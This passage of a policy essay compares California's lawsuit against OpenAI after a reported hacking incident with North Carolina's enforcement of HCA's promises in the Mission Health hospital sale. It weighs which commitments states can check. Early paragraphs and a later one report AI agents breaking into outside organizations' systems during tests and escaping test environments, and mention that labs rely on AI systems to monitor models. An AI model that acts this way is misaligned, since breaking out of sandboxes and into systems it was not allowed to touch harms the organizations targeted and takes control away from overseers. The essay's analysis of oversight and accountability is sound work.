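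California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct alleged in the state's lawsuit (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office.

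OpenAI is right that other labs have this problem too. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organizations' systems during tests, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that outside evaluators told Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing. But OpenAI's agents coordinated on a much larger scale, and the shared technical problem doesn't excuse OpenAI from the safety promises it had made to the states, which its rivals had not made.

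California didn't need the memorandum to bring this case, because the state is relying on laws that apply to any company. Unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, whereas the memorandum has none. The state can also focus on whether OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards were misleading, without having to prove what the directors were thinking when they made a safety decision.

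On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Direct access should let them find problems that visiting regulators would miss. But the assessments are a pilot run by OpenAI, and the memorandum doesn't require the company to continue them.

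A penalty makes a promise easier to enforce, but it also gives a company that writes its own promises a reason to promise less. OpenAI's response to another California law, the AI safety law SB 53, suggests this effect. Under SB 53, a developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to comply with SB 53 and a European code. Not for Private Gain found it weaker than the company's older voluntary one. For example, the older framework called for outside testing, while the new one stated only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

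### Mission Health

The sale of Mission Health, a nonprofit system of six hospitals based in Asheville, North Carolina, came with detailed terms and an outside monitor. HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, bought the system in February 2019 for about $1.5 billion. The money went to a new conversion foundation, the Dogwood Health Trust. Like Bonta and Jennings, the state's attorney general, Josh Stein, agreed not to object after negotiating better terms.

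HCA promised to keep the hospitals open and continue a list of services for ten years, up from the five it first offered. It also agreed to maintain a charity-care policy, replace an old hospital in Franklin and build a 120-bed psychiatric hospital. Dogwood hired an independent monitor, Gibbins Advisors, to check HCA's compliance.

HCA opened the new Franklin hospital in 2022 and the psychiatric hospital in 2023. The promises to build them were easy to enforce because anyone could see whether the buildings existed. The monitor generally found that HCA was complying with the agreement, but patients and staff complained of nursing shortages, long waits in the emergency department and many doctors leaving. The monitor could do little about this because its job was to check the terms of the sale, which set no clear standards for staffing or quality.

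Stein sued in December 2023, alleging that HCA had broken its promise to continue emergency, trauma and cancer care. He argued that badly reduced versions of those services did not satisfy the promise. HCA replied that Mission still provided the services and that the purchase agreement promised nothing about their quality. It asked the court to declare that it had complied. Stein's reading fits the purpose of the promise better, since a town gains little from an emergency department that can't treat people in time. But HCA could rely on the contract's wording, while Stein had to ask the court to read a quality standard into it.

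Federal regulators got results much faster than Stein's lawsuit did. In early 2024 they found that failures at Mission's main hospital had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", their most serious finding, and threatened to end its Medicare funding. HCA submitted a correction plan, and the regulators lifted the finding within weeks. The lawsuit was still unresolved when Stein became governor in January 2025, more than a year after he filed it, and it passed to his successor as attorney general, Jeff Jackson.

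North Carolina had some advantages that California and Delaware lack. Dogwood received cash, so it had no financial reason to protect HCA, and it could pay a monitor who worked for neither the company nor the state. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but most of the Foundation's board members are also company directors, and nearly all of its wealth is in company shares. OpenAI's terms last longer, though. HCA's main service promises expire after ten years, while the California memorandum continues until both sides agree in writing to end it.

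### Which promises the states can enforce

Promises with visible results have worked best. HCA built the hospitals and OpenAI appointed the director, and neither state had to sue. A promise to preserve a service is harder to enforce when the contract doesn't say how good the service must be. OpenAI's promise of safety oversight has the same weakness, because a committee can meet without having enough staff to examine the models. The promise that directors will think only of the mission is the hardest to enforce, because a breach depends on their motives.

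The states could replace some of these vague duties with ones they can check. They could require OpenAI to report every escape from a test environment to the safety committee within a day, and to record why the committee allowed each release. The Foundation could commit to a minimum number of full-time safety staff who don't report to the company. An independent monitor could then test whether the records were accurate. Mission's experience suggests that the monitor would need the right to judge the quality of the oversight, not just whether the committee existed.

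If California's lawsuit ends in a court-approved settlement, OpenAI could agree to an outside monitor and fixed penalties for breaking its terms. The company would be a party to the settlement, and the state could ask that the company, rather than the charity, pay any penalties.
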